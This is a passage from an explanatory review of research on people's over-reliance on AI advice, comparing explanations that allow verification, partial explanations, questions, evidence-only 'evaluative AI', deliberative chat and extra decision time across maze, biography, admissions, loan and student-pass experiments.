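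It is unclear whether the results extend beyond mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had already begun two experiments in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They suggest that even five paragraphs were easy to skim, and some participants reported skimming. That may be right, but they explain the weak result in medium mazes in much the same way. If researchers decide that a task was too easy only after an explanation has failed to help, the cost-benefit account can fit almost any result. A proper test needs to measure the effort a task takes separately from whether the explanation helped.

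### What makes an answer checkable

Fok and Weld (2023) make a similar argument in *In Search of Verifiability*. They ask when a person and an AI perform better together than either would alone, which is a more demanding goal than reducing over-reliance. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation, and that it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer.

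Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking one is quick. Finding a way through a maze may mean exploring most of it, whereas checking a highlighted route takes time proportional to the route's length. A small change to the question can remove this advantage. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a route to one exit proves only that a person can reach it. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three.

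The same kind of explanation can therefore settle one question and not another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, an AI can answer "Ulm" and settle the matter by highlighting a sentence that says so in a reliable biography. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader has to read the rest to discover that the review ends by calling the film terrible. This may be why Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, since one type can include both cases.

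A fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives some support to this distinction. Explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and described how it bore on the AI's verdict did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. But in earlier studies, explanations that summarised the case for a verdict had persuaded people of wrong conclusions.

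Fok and Weld also sort 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did equally well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, knowing the outcomes.

Checking a route through a maze can prove that an exit is reachable, but not that it's unreachable, because there may be another way through. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by letting routes cross walls only when the AI's answer was wrong. A real AI can give bad reasons for a right answer, and someone who rejects the answer because of them under-relies on the AI.

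*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes the claim that useful explanations must allow verification. It argues that usefulness and verifiability coincide only when an explanation directly reveals the truth, and that an explanation can also help by being correlated with the truth. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung. This doesn't show that the patient is healthy, but it gives the doctor good reason to doubt the diagnosis. So an explanation can be useful without allowing verification, although explanations that people can check should still help the most.

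In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos notes that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task. More capable AI does not automatically solve this. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a language model had answered competition mathematics problems correctly. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning.

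Zhu and colleagues then used language models in place of human judges to compare the reasoning of seven models. On their measure, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because the reasoning behind their wrong answers was harder to fault. Adding outside information, such as inconsistencies with the model's other attempts at the same problem, helped, but rewording the reasoning didn't.

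### Long searches and ambiguous cases

Larger mazes take longer to solve, but a maze always has one clear answer. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied cases that are hard because several answers seem plausible. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and 97 of the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against its suggestion.

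Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it when they worked without AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8,

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. One of the easy biographies describes a woman with a degree in elementary education who began her teaching career at an elementary school. The AI called her a professor. One of the hard ones describes a former Harvard professor of public policy with a doctorate in organisational behaviour. The AI again said professor, but the right answer according to the dataset was psychologist.

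The published regression coefficients imply roughly these rates of agreement with the AI's wrong answers:

| Difficulty of the biography | No AI | Advice only | Advice with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (below 0.25) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (0.25 to 0.5) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (above 0.5) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The highlights reduced over-reliance on the AI when biographies were easy, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose. In the statistical model, it reaches zero at a difficulty of about 0.5, where only 60% of people working alone choose the same answer. The evidence for this trend is modest (*p* = 0.039). The corresponding trend in accuracy was not significant, nor were the differences between the two AI conditions within each band of difficulty.

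On hard biographies, about half the people who saw no AI advice chose the AI's wrong answer anyway, and "professor" is a reasonable description of someone who taught at Harvard for ten years. Much of the 77% agreement would therefore have occurred without the AI.

Explanations thus helped most with the hardest mazes and the easiest biographies. A highlighted route remains easy to check even in a large maze. In an ambiguous biography, highlighted words show that "Harvard" and "professor" influenced the AI, but not whether those words should have outweighed the doctorate. With an easy biography, the reader already knows the answer and can see that the AI's reasons are poor. The benefit of an explanation depends on how hard the answer is to check, which can rise with the difficulty of the task or stay low. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers often ignore task difficulty when they measure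 reliance, so some of the small average effects in the literature may combine cases where explanations helped with cases where they couldn't.

### Effort or habit?

Dual-process theory and the cost-benefit account both assume that people avoid mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues expect people to apply a general rule about the AI's competence unless the interface makes them stop and think, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues expect them to check the advice without prompting if checking is easy and a right answer is worth enough. The highlighted mazes support the second view, because over-reliance fell without any cognitive forcing.

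The easy biographies are harder for the cost-benefit account to explain. People working alone chose the AI's wrong answer only 4% of the time, but people who saw the advice chose it 21% of the time. If the right profession is obvious from a few sentences, accepting the advice saves little effort, so a habit of following the AI seems a more natural explanation. The cost-benefit account could still be right, though, because reading takes some effort and a right answer earned a bonus of only one penny.

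A sharper test would be a brief prompt to think again that gave no new information. It would barely change the costs and benefits, so it should have little effect if the cost-benefit account is right. If the dual-process account is right, it could be enough to start deliberation.

The cost-benefit account also suggests that more decision time should help when people can use it to check the AI's answer. With a few more seconds, a person can finish tracing a route through a maze and find the wall it crosses, but may get no closer to deciding between two professions that both fit a biography. Lack of time can also make an explanation useless in practice. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to examine feature-based explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

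## Partial explanations and explanations posed as questions

Highlighting a route across a maze leaves the user little to check. Some designers deliberately leave the user more to do by giving only part of the AI's reasons, turning the reasons into a question or leaving out the recommendation. They hope that people who have to supply the missing piece will think harder about the case. This is a form of cognitive forcing that changes what an explanation contains, whereas the forcing designs in the meal experiment mostly changed when the advice appeared.

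### Leaving out some of the reasons

Sander de Jong, Ville Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. Ghosh and colleagues describe these as explanations that withhold some of the AI's reasoning so that users have to reconstruct it. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a diagram of points connected by lines that each have a length. In the other, 210 people corrected short texts. An AI made suggestions with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

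As an invented example, suppose an AI is asked for the shortest route from A to D. It suggests going through B, along lines of length 5 and 4, when the route through C has lengths of 4 and 3. A full explanation might give the totals for both routes, 9 and 7, which exposes the mistake. A partial explanation might give only the 9 and leave the user to add up the alternative. Adding it up would reveal the error, but to a user who skips that step, the total of 9 could seem to support the AI's suggestion.

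Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits better with the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations mainly help people check the answer, since a partial explanation would help more than none but less than a full one. If partial explanations worked mainly by making people think about what was left out, they should have reduced over-reliance the most.

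The gap in the explanation may still have made people think more, but not enough to make up for the missing information. For example, if half of users read a full explanation carefully and catch six errors in ten, while the rest catch none, users catch three in ten overall. If a partial explanation led 70% of users to read carefully but let them catch only four errors in ten, the overall rate would fall slightly, to 2.8 in ten, even though more people were thinking carefully. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to measure how carefully people read as well as how often they accept wrong suggestions.

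How people responded also depended on the difficulty of the problem. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026), which looks back on the study, reports that participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason alone and otherwise relied on the AI. This is a difficulty for explanations that leave gaps, because people most need help with problems they can't solve themselves, which are also the ones where they are least able to fill a gap. The benefit also depended on need for cognition, much as in the meal experiment.

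These results cover only wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether partial explanations also made people reject more correct ones. That could easily happen, since a user who fails to complete the reasoning has less reason to accept a correct suggestion.

A designer might still choose a partial explanation to keep people in practice, even though a full one prevents more errors in the short term. De Jong suggests that withholding the AI's advice may help novices learn to reason, while experts who can already judge the advice may find this tedious. But single-session experiments can't show whether partial explanations preserve people's skills.

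### Asking instead of telling

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that kept the AI's reasons but left out its conclusion. Their 210 participants judged whether statements were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the reasons given. The experiment compared three conditions: an AI recommendation with an ordinary causal explanation, the AI's reasoning posed as a question, and no feedback.

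One item was about whether equality of opportunity is an ideal that people can realise. A simpler, invented example is the argument "My grandfather smoked every day and lived to 95, so smoking is harmless." An ordinary explanation would be that the argument is invalid because one long life does not show that smoking is harmless. Posed as a question, the explanation becomes "If one man smoked every day and lived to 95, does it follow that smoking is harmless?" The reader has to produce the explanation by answering the question, so Danry and colleagues call the method AI-supported self-explanation.

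The questions made people significantly more accurate at recognising logically flawed statements than ordinary explanations or no feedback did. They also made people keener to check the information against other sources.

This need not contradict the result for partial explanations, because the two methods leave out different things. In the smoking example, the question identifies the weak step in the argument and leaves the reader to judge only whether that step holds, which most readers can do in a second or two. In the invented graph, the partial explanation leaves out the sum that would expose the error. Leaving work for the user probably helps most when the work is small and the explanation shows where to do it.

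Danry and colleagues' finding is about recognising flaws in arguments with the help of an AI that has correctly found them, which is different from catching the AI's own mistakes. There is also no direct equivalent of rejecting correct advice, because a question contains no verdict to reject. The nearest equivalent is calling a sound argument invalid. "Does it follow that...?" tends to suggest that the answer is no, and people who always took the hint would reject more flawed arguments but also more sound ones. Better recognition of flawed statements does not by itself rule this out.

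Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, says Danry and colleagues' interface could reduce over-reliance. It warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

A small study of clinicians suggests one reason for caution. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, argue that an ordinary explanation works backwards from the AI's answer to the data, whereas a question can help a person reason forwards to their own decision. They copied a program that clinicians already use to choose treatments for chronic low back pain and added five questions beside its predictions. One question is whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", with a note that this would raise the expected effectiveness of surgery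 from 23.40% to 46.32%. The program finds such questions by trying every combination of patient details and picking the smallest change with the greatest effect on the prediction.

Fischer and colleagues interviewed six spine specialists, who generally doubted that the questions would help them reflect. They already considered factors such as previous operations, and thought others, such as the patient's age, were less important. But they thought questions could remind them to check something at the end of a long day, or help novices see how the program works. For example, the program gives weight to previous surgery, while a specialist may regard an operation from 20 years ago as negligible. A question about the date of the operation might keep a novice who didn't know this from accepting a misleading prediction. The interviews didn't record decisions, so they don't measure over-reliance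 or under-reliance.

Questions can also introduce errors. When Fischer and colleagues asked a language model to turn explanations into questions, a few questions mentioned details that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. A clinician working out the answer may not notice a false detail in the question.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes removing the recommendation as well. In most decision support, the AI picks an answer and explains why it is right, an approach Miller calls "recommend and defend". In the alternative, "evaluative AI", the person considers the possible answers and the AI supplies evidence for and against each one without choosing between them, so the user has no suggested answer to accept by habit or anchor on.

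*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a web-based tool that does this for skin cancer. A user looks at an image of a skin lesion and sees positive and negative evidence for different diagnoses. The tool measures the evidence with a quantity from statistics called the weight of evidence. For a piece of evidence *e* and a hypothesis *h*, it is usually defined as

*w* = ln [*P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*)],

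the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it.

In an invented example, 60% of melanomas have an irregular border, but only 15% of other marks do. An irregular border has a weight of ln(60/15), or about 1.39, in favour of melanoma. If 20% of melanomas and 60% of other marks have an even colour, an even colour has a weight of ln(20/60), or about −1.10. If the two features are independent within each group, their weights add up, so a mark with both has a total weight of about 0.29 in favour of melanoma.

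A user can therefore estimate what the AI would have recommended by adding up the weights. Unlike with a recommendation, a dermatologist who thinks the program has misread the border can disregard that item and keep the rest. But the weights leave out how common the disease is. If one such mark in ten is a melanoma, a total of 0.29 raises the probability from 10% to only about 13%. Without a recommendation, users have to account for this themselves, and someone who asked only whether the evidence for melanoma outweighed the evidence against it would greatly overestimate the danger.

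Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the proposal directly in *Towards the New XAI*. They compared showing people the weights of evidence for each hypothesis with giving them a recommendation or only an explanation. People who saw the evidence for each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those in either other condition. They also used the information in a materially different way.

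Under-reliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation, so people accepted somewhat fewer right answers. The AI recommended nothing in the evidence condition, so reliance there presumably means agreeing with the answer the model favoured. Accuracy still rose, so people must have gained more correct decisions where the model was wrong than they lost where it was right. That net gain depends on how often the model errs, and the same interface may do less well with an AI that is usually right.

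*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort because users have to weigh evidence, and that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation. It considers the effort worthwhile when the stakes are at least moderate, someone is accountable for the outcome and there is time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may be the better choice for decisions at scale. Evaluative AI therefore needs some extra decision time to work, so a hurried user might get less from it than from an ordinary recommendation.

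### Questions about an AI's plan

The experiments discussed so far concern single answers. Ghosh and colleagues applied questions to the longer plans and drafts that an AI produced for writing tasks. Each participant reviewed five of these, which the researchers had prepared so that everyone saw the same material. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake. In one task, the AI had to analyse reviews of a note-taking app, many of which complained about lost reminders and unreliable syncing. The plan included a step to emphasise the positives, so the draft described a largely positive user experience. In another task, the plan for summarising a council meeting left out the follow-up actions that the instructions had asked for.

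Participants rated how ready the work was, answered their group's questions, then rated it again and wrote feedback. The "assumptions" group chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted, either by picking from a list or by writing their own answer. The "what if" group chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. Another group did both exercises, and the control group only clicked a button to proceed. The researchers measured over-reliance and under-reliance from the written feedback.

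Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group, and the only significant difference was between these two (*p* = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Neither group differed significantly from the group that had no questions.

People showed no sign of becoming less willing to accept good work. Under-reliance was also lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the control group, though none of these differences was significant.

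The assumptions exercise was not very demanding. Overall mental load for the tasks did not differ significantly between the four groups (*p* = 0.39). When participants rated the questions alone, those about assumptions seemed the least demanding, and were significantly less demanding than both exercises together. In separate interviews with 12 people, one called the "what if" questions "more mental work than I expected".

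Participants rated the "what if" questions and the questions about assumptions as similarly helpful, with no significant difference, but rated the combination as significantly more helpful than either exercise alone. Six of the 12 people interviewed preferred the assumptions exercise overall, and four preferred "what if". The evidence that people favour the less effective exercise is therefore weak.

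A more serious problem is that the paper's two analyses of accuracy give opposite results. Accuracy here means correctly noticing a mistake or correctly finding none. The main text ranks the groups by observed accuracy, while an appendix estimates accuracy with a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and tasks.

| Questions answered | Participants | Rank by observed accuracy | Accuracy according to the model |
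|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1st | 33% |
| Both | 59 | 2nd | 42% |
| None | 60 | 3rd | 52% |
| "What if" | 50 | 4th | 58% |

The researchers most likely coded the outcome backwards in the model, so that its percentages are rates of misjudgement. The model also shows higher accuracy on the plans that contained a mistake than on the others, whereas the main text reports lower accuracy on them. If the coding is reversed, the model strengthens the case for the assumptions exercise, which would have cut the odds of a misjudgement by more than half compared with no questions (odds ratio 0.45, *p* = 0.002). But the appendix also gives *p* = 0.33 for the same two groups after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the exercise's advantage remains uncertain.

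It is also unclear why the assumptions exercise worked better. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to its focus on the premises of a plan, which suits the way people judge writing, while "what if" questions require them to imagine consequences. The content of the questions offers a simpler explanation. In the app task, the two options for the faulty step more or less told readers what was wrong with the plan: one was that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence "and that is most important", and the other was that a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive.

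Participants had to examine only one step, so some will have missed this hint, although on average they looked at several. In the council task, the mistake was a missing step, which no question about the existing steps could point to as directly. Comparing over-reliance on these two tasks could help show whether the exercise taught people to examine the AI's assumptions or simply gave them clues.

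The exercises did at least change what people looked at. Five of the 12 people interviewed had at first focused on the draft. The questions led people to return to steps of the plan they had skipped, and often to the source material.

The "what if" questions come close to testing dual-process theory against the cost-benefit account, because they followed a fixed template and gave people no new information about the plan. Over-reliance was no lower in the "what if" group than in the control group, which favours the cost-benefit account. But the questions were about which step mattered most, and a person can explain at length why reading the reviews is important without noticing that the report leaves out the complaints.

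## Discussing a decision with the AI point by point

In the experiments on questions and plans, people answered prompts but got no reply, so someone who agreed with most of the AI's reasons but disputed one had no way to raise the point. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a system that lets people argue with an AI about each reason separately. Their paper, *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, appeared at the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction.

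### One applicant, factor by factor

The task was to predict whether an American university would admit an applicant to graduate school. Each synthetic profile listed about ten factors, including test scores, grade point average (GPA), major, country and the strength of the recommendation letters.

The person first moves a slider for each factor to show how far it raises or lowers the applicant's chances. The sliders add up to an overall estimate. The person sees the AI's sliders, which come from a simple statistical model, only after submitting their own. A language model, GPT-3.5, handles the conversation.

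In an example from Ma and colleagues, the person sets GPA at −5 percentage points and the AI sets it at +13. The system points out the disagreement and invites the person to justify their view. The person might type, as one participant did, "Business applications are highly competitive, so a higher GPA is required." The language model classifies this as a point about GPA and major together. A program then looks up relevant figures in the training data, such as how this GPA ranks among business applicants, and the language model writes a reply that must be consistent with the statistical model.

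The language model also rates the person's argument on nine qualities, such as clarity, evidence and logic, which give a strength *S* between 0 and 1. If *U* is the AI's uncertainty, also between 0 and 1, its new opinion on the factor is

*O*(new) = [(1 − *U*) · *O*(AI) + *S* · *O*(person)] / (1 − *U* + *S*).

With invented values of *U* = 0.4 and *S* = 0.6, the two opinions count equally, and the AI's figure for GPA drops from +13 to +4. Its overall estimate also drops by nine points, which could turn "admit" into "reject" in a borderline case. The person can then revise or keep their own slider setting, continue the argument, or move to another factor. They also make the final decision.

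The formula can only move the AI's position towards the person's. Even an AI with no uncertainty moves halfway when the person's argument gets the highest score. Because the score measures the quality of the argument, a persuasive person can talk the AI out of a correct recommendation.

### What the discussion changed

Ma and colleagues recruited 174 people who had once been admitted to an American graduate programme, though none served on an admissions committee. Attention checks left 153 valid responses. Of these, 48 participants used the discussion system and 54 decided alone. The other 51 gave an overall estimate, saw the AI's recommendation and how much each factor contributed to it, and then made a final decision.

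Each participant judged four applicants. The statistical model was right on 80% of the profiles held back for testing, but Ma and colleagues deliberately picked hard cases, on which it was right only half the time.

| | Advice with explanation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52% | 60% |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 65% | 47% |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 29% | 32% |
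| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing at first | 51% | 23% |
| Median weight of advice | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in under-reliance. People in the discussion group accepted 68% of the right advice and 47% of the wrong advice, a gap of 21 points, compared with 6 points in the explanation group. The discussion group was evidently better at telling right advice from wrong, since general distrust of the AI would have lowered acceptance of both alike.

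However, each person saw only about two correct AI recommendations. The published standard deviations suggest that the true change in under-reliance could be anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 14, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial rise.

The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people accepted advice at the same rates from an AI that was right 80% of the time, the discussion group would decide correctly 65% of the time and the explanation group 64%. The advantage would disappear once the AI was right about 86% of the time, and both groups would do worse than someone who always followed it. These figures are rough, because people would probably behave differently on easier cases. Ma and colleagues recommend discussion for cases that are hard for both the person and the AI, and make no claim about other cases.

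### Was it the discussion?

Both groups had to form an opinion before they saw the advice. Ma and colleagues therefore argue that this form of cognitive forcing can't explain the difference, and they credit the discussion. But they acknowledge they can't say which parts of the system produced the benefit. The two groups also differed in several ways besides the discussion.

The discussion group did more thinking before the advice appeared, because they took a position on every factor while the explanation group gave a single estimate. This may have helped them see where the AI went wrong or made them more attached to their own views. Their median weight of advice was only 0.09, so most of them hardly moved towards the AI.

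People who decided alone tended to do better than the explanation group and worse than the discussion group, though neither difference was significant. Ignoring the AI would therefore have been reasonable here, and some of the fall in over-reliance may have come from people sticking to their first answer without noticing the AI's mistake.

The discussion group could also learn from the chat where an applicant's GPA or test score ranked among all applicants, which the explanation group never saw. One participant called such details "extremely helpful". Showing the rankings beside the profile, without any discussion, might have had the same effect.

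Another possible cause is that when the AI revises its recommendation, people may conclude that the original was weak, whether or not it was. Three participants said the unexplained changes made them doubt the AI's original opinions, and another wondered whether it was programmed to respond that way. The discussion group rated the AI's trustworthiness at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.5 in the explanation group.

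Of the 48 participants, 43 found the discussion helpful and 21 said it helped them identify problems with the AI. Fifteen noticed that the AI was biased. It added 11 points for applicants from the United States and took off 4 for those from Asia. "Why does their country matter?" one of them asked. But the explanation group saw the same kind of figures and had no chat where they could object, so nobody knows how many of them also noticed the bias.

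A fairer test would give both groups the same sliders, rankings and time, and vary only whether the AI replied. A further comparison could show whether it matters that the AI can revise its advice.

The discussion group also spent seven times as long on each decision, but another experiment makes it unlikely that the extra time alone was enough.

### When more conversation made things worse

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications with an AI that was right about seven of them. Everyone answered alone first. One group then saw only the AI's advice, and a second could also browse five kinds of explanation on a dashboard. Two more groups got the same explanations through a chat in which they chose questions from menus, and for one of these groups the chat also steered people back to the three factors they had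 considered most important. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4.

| | Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | Correct decisions | Average minutes for the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 |
| Menu chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 |
| Menu chat about the person's own factors | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 |
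| GPT-4 chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 |

People who could question the GPT-4 chatbot switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one almost nine times in ten, significantly more often than people with the dashboard. They also took 40 minutes longer than those who saw only the advice, or about four minutes more per application. That is slightly more than the extra time in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but over-reliance went up instead of down.

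He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have explored an explanation believe they understand more than they do. Of the groups given explanations, the GPT-4 group was the worst at naming the factors that most influenced the AI's advice, which supports this idea.

In He and colleagues' chats, people asked questions and received reasons for the AI's answer. Ma and colleagues' system instead asked people for their own reasons, and the AI could back down. Having to defend a view may protect people from over-reliance better than hearing the AI defend one. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the tasks and the AI's accuracy also differed between the studies, and steering people back to their own factors made no significant difference in the loan experiment.

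### Correct beliefs without lasting skill

People can also agree with a correct AI without learning to judge for themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, first released in October 2025. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each one with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Then they judged four new items without help.

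The chatbot, based on GPT-4o with a web search, tried to persuade people of the right answer. The researchers had tested it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. Following its advice was therefore always right, so the study measures learning rather than over-reliance.

The conversations raised accuracy on the discussed items by an average of 21 percentage points, and people who were wrong at first changed their minds in 81% of conversations. But on the new items that followed, unaided accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline was in spotting fakes. Accuracy on real items barely changed, so people had not simply become more willing to believe everything.

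This doesn't prove that the chatbot damaged anyone's judgement. No group did the same task without AI, so boredom, tiredness or harder items in later weeks could have contributed. The judgements people made at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, are a better test of lasting skill. These were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, not a significant change (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7). The interval is consistent with a real decline but with hardly any improvement.

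Many participants nevertheless thought they were learning. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as initial sceptics who gradually gained confidence in the AI. One complained in week 0 that the AI cited no sources, but by week 4 said it had taught them to compare several sources.

The style of conversation may matter. People tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own after the chatbot had asked them guiding questions (r = 0.29, *p* = 0.047), which fits Danry and colleagues' earlier result with explanations phrased as questions. But the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, and with that many, one result this strong could easily arise by chance.

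### What conversation adds, and what it costs

In a conversation, an AI can answer the objections a person actually has instead of trying to anticipate them, which can make it more persuasive than a written explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking to an AI shifted political opinions more than reading a 200-word message written by AI, by 41% with one model and 52% with another. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

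An AI can also persuade people of wrong answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had an AI argue against correct answers that people were very sure of. Conversation persuaded them 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a one-line hint. However, the hint gave no reasons, so the arguments may have mattered more than the back-and-forth.

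*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that conversation was about as persuasive as static text but left people more certain of their position, whether or not they had changed it. This added certainty is useful to someone deciding whether to follow an AI only if their position is right.

Ma and colleagues' system is the most promising of these for reducing over-reliance, but it is slow. A typical decision took nearly four minutes, compared with about half a minute for advice with an explanation. Over 100 cases as hard as theirs, the system would take more than five and a half extra hours and produce about seven more correct decisions, or roughly 45 minutes for each mistake avoided. That much extra time may be reasonable for university admissions or cancer diagnosis, but not for moderating online comments.

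People may also stop discussing decisions this way when they have many to make. When Ma and colleagues had participants assess eight or ten applicants in a pilot study, sessions took more than an hour. After three or four applicants, participants stopped discussing their disagreements with the AI and just moved the sliders.

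## Predicting whether students pass: more seconds for each decision

Discussing a case with the AI can add more than three minutes to each decision. Rastogi and colleagues instead tested giving people up to 15 more seconds with the case and the AI's answer on the screen. Participants read ten facts about a student, saw an AI's prediction of whether the student would pass a class, and then made their own prediction. In the first experiment, people with more time rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions. In the second, the researchers reserved the extra time for cases in which the AI's confidence was low, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

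### Anchoring as an exponent

Rastogi and colleagues begin with a rational person who combines all the evidence by Bayes' theorem. They then represent biases as exponents that give some of the evidence too much or too little weight. In terms of odds, the model is

odds that the student passes = *D*^α × *A*^β × *P*^γ.

*P* is the prior odds of passing, before the person knows anything about the student. If three-quarters of students pass, *P* is 3. *D* is the probability of the facts about the student if the student passes, divided by their probability if the student fails. Facts that are twice as common among students who pass give a *D* of 2. *A* is the same ratio for the AI's prediction.

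For a rational person, the exponents are all 1. In anchoring, β is above 1, and the facts and the prior count for less than they should. The formula can also describe other biases. Someone with confirmation bias has a γ above 1 and gives the prior too much weight. Someone with a negative β treats the AI's prediction as a reason to believe the opposite, as people sometimes do when an adviser offers only weak evidence.

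Suppose half of all students pass, and an AI that is right 85% of the time predicts that a certain student will pass. Students who pass get this prediction 85% of the time and students who fail get it 15% of the time, so *A* is 85/15, or about 5.7. But this student has missed many classes and failed before, and a record like that is ten times as common among students who fail, so *D* is 1/10. A rational person multiplies the two to get odds of 0.57, a 36% chance of passing, and rejects the AI's prediction. For someone with a β of 2, the AI's prediction counts as 5.7 squared, or about 32. The odds become 3.2, a 76% chance of passing, so they follow the AI.

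Nobody can observe β directly, so the researchers measured how often people agreed with the AI. The higher β is, the more often people choose the AI's answer. They point out that agreement is informative only when the person has some reason to choose a different answer.

People also agree with the AI more often when they give the facts too little weight. In the example, someone with a β of 1 but an α of 0.5, perhaps because they only skimmed the facts, estimates a 64% chance of passing and follows the AI too. Rastogi and colleagues count this as part of anchoring. But if people mainly need time to read, extra seconds would help them just as much without any AI. Their experiment could not test this because it did not also vary the time for people working alone.

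The model also treats the facts and the AI's prediction as independent evidence. In the first experiment, the AI calculated its prediction from the same ten facts that participants saw, so a person who gives full weight to both counts some of the evidence twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, call this mistake "signal dependence neglect". A participant who could read the facts as well as the AI should have given its prediction no weight. Few people could do that after a short practice session, so the prediction still deserved some weight, but probably less than a β of 1 implies.

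### Ten seconds or twenty-five

For the first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 47 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $4.50 each for about 27 minutes of work. The cases came from a public dataset of 1,044 results in mathematics and Portuguese classes. The ten facts included the parents' education and jobs, weekly hours of study, absences and past failures. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted facts to estimate a probability.

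Participants first practised on 15 students. After each answer, they saw whether the student had passed and what the AI had predicted. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and picked practice cases that matched this figure. The AI was right only 66.5% of the time on the set of students from which the later cases came.

The main part had 36 students. For eight of them, the researchers reversed a correct prediction that the AI had made with moderate confidence before showing it to participants. Because the AI also made mistakes of its own, only 21 of the 36 predictions shown (58.3%) were correct. Each participant worked through four blocks of nine students. The time per student was 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, with a different time for each block and the order chosen at random. Every block contained two reversed predictions.

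People disagreed with 48% of the flipped predictions when they had 10 seconds and with 67% when they had 25. A straight line fitted to the results rises by 1 percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), or about 15 points over 15 seconds (1.5 to 27).

The interval is wide because each person saw only two flipped predictions at each time level. The 47 participants gave 94 answers to flipped predictions with 10 seconds and 94 with 25 seconds, so the rise from 48% to 67% amounts to about 18 more rejections.

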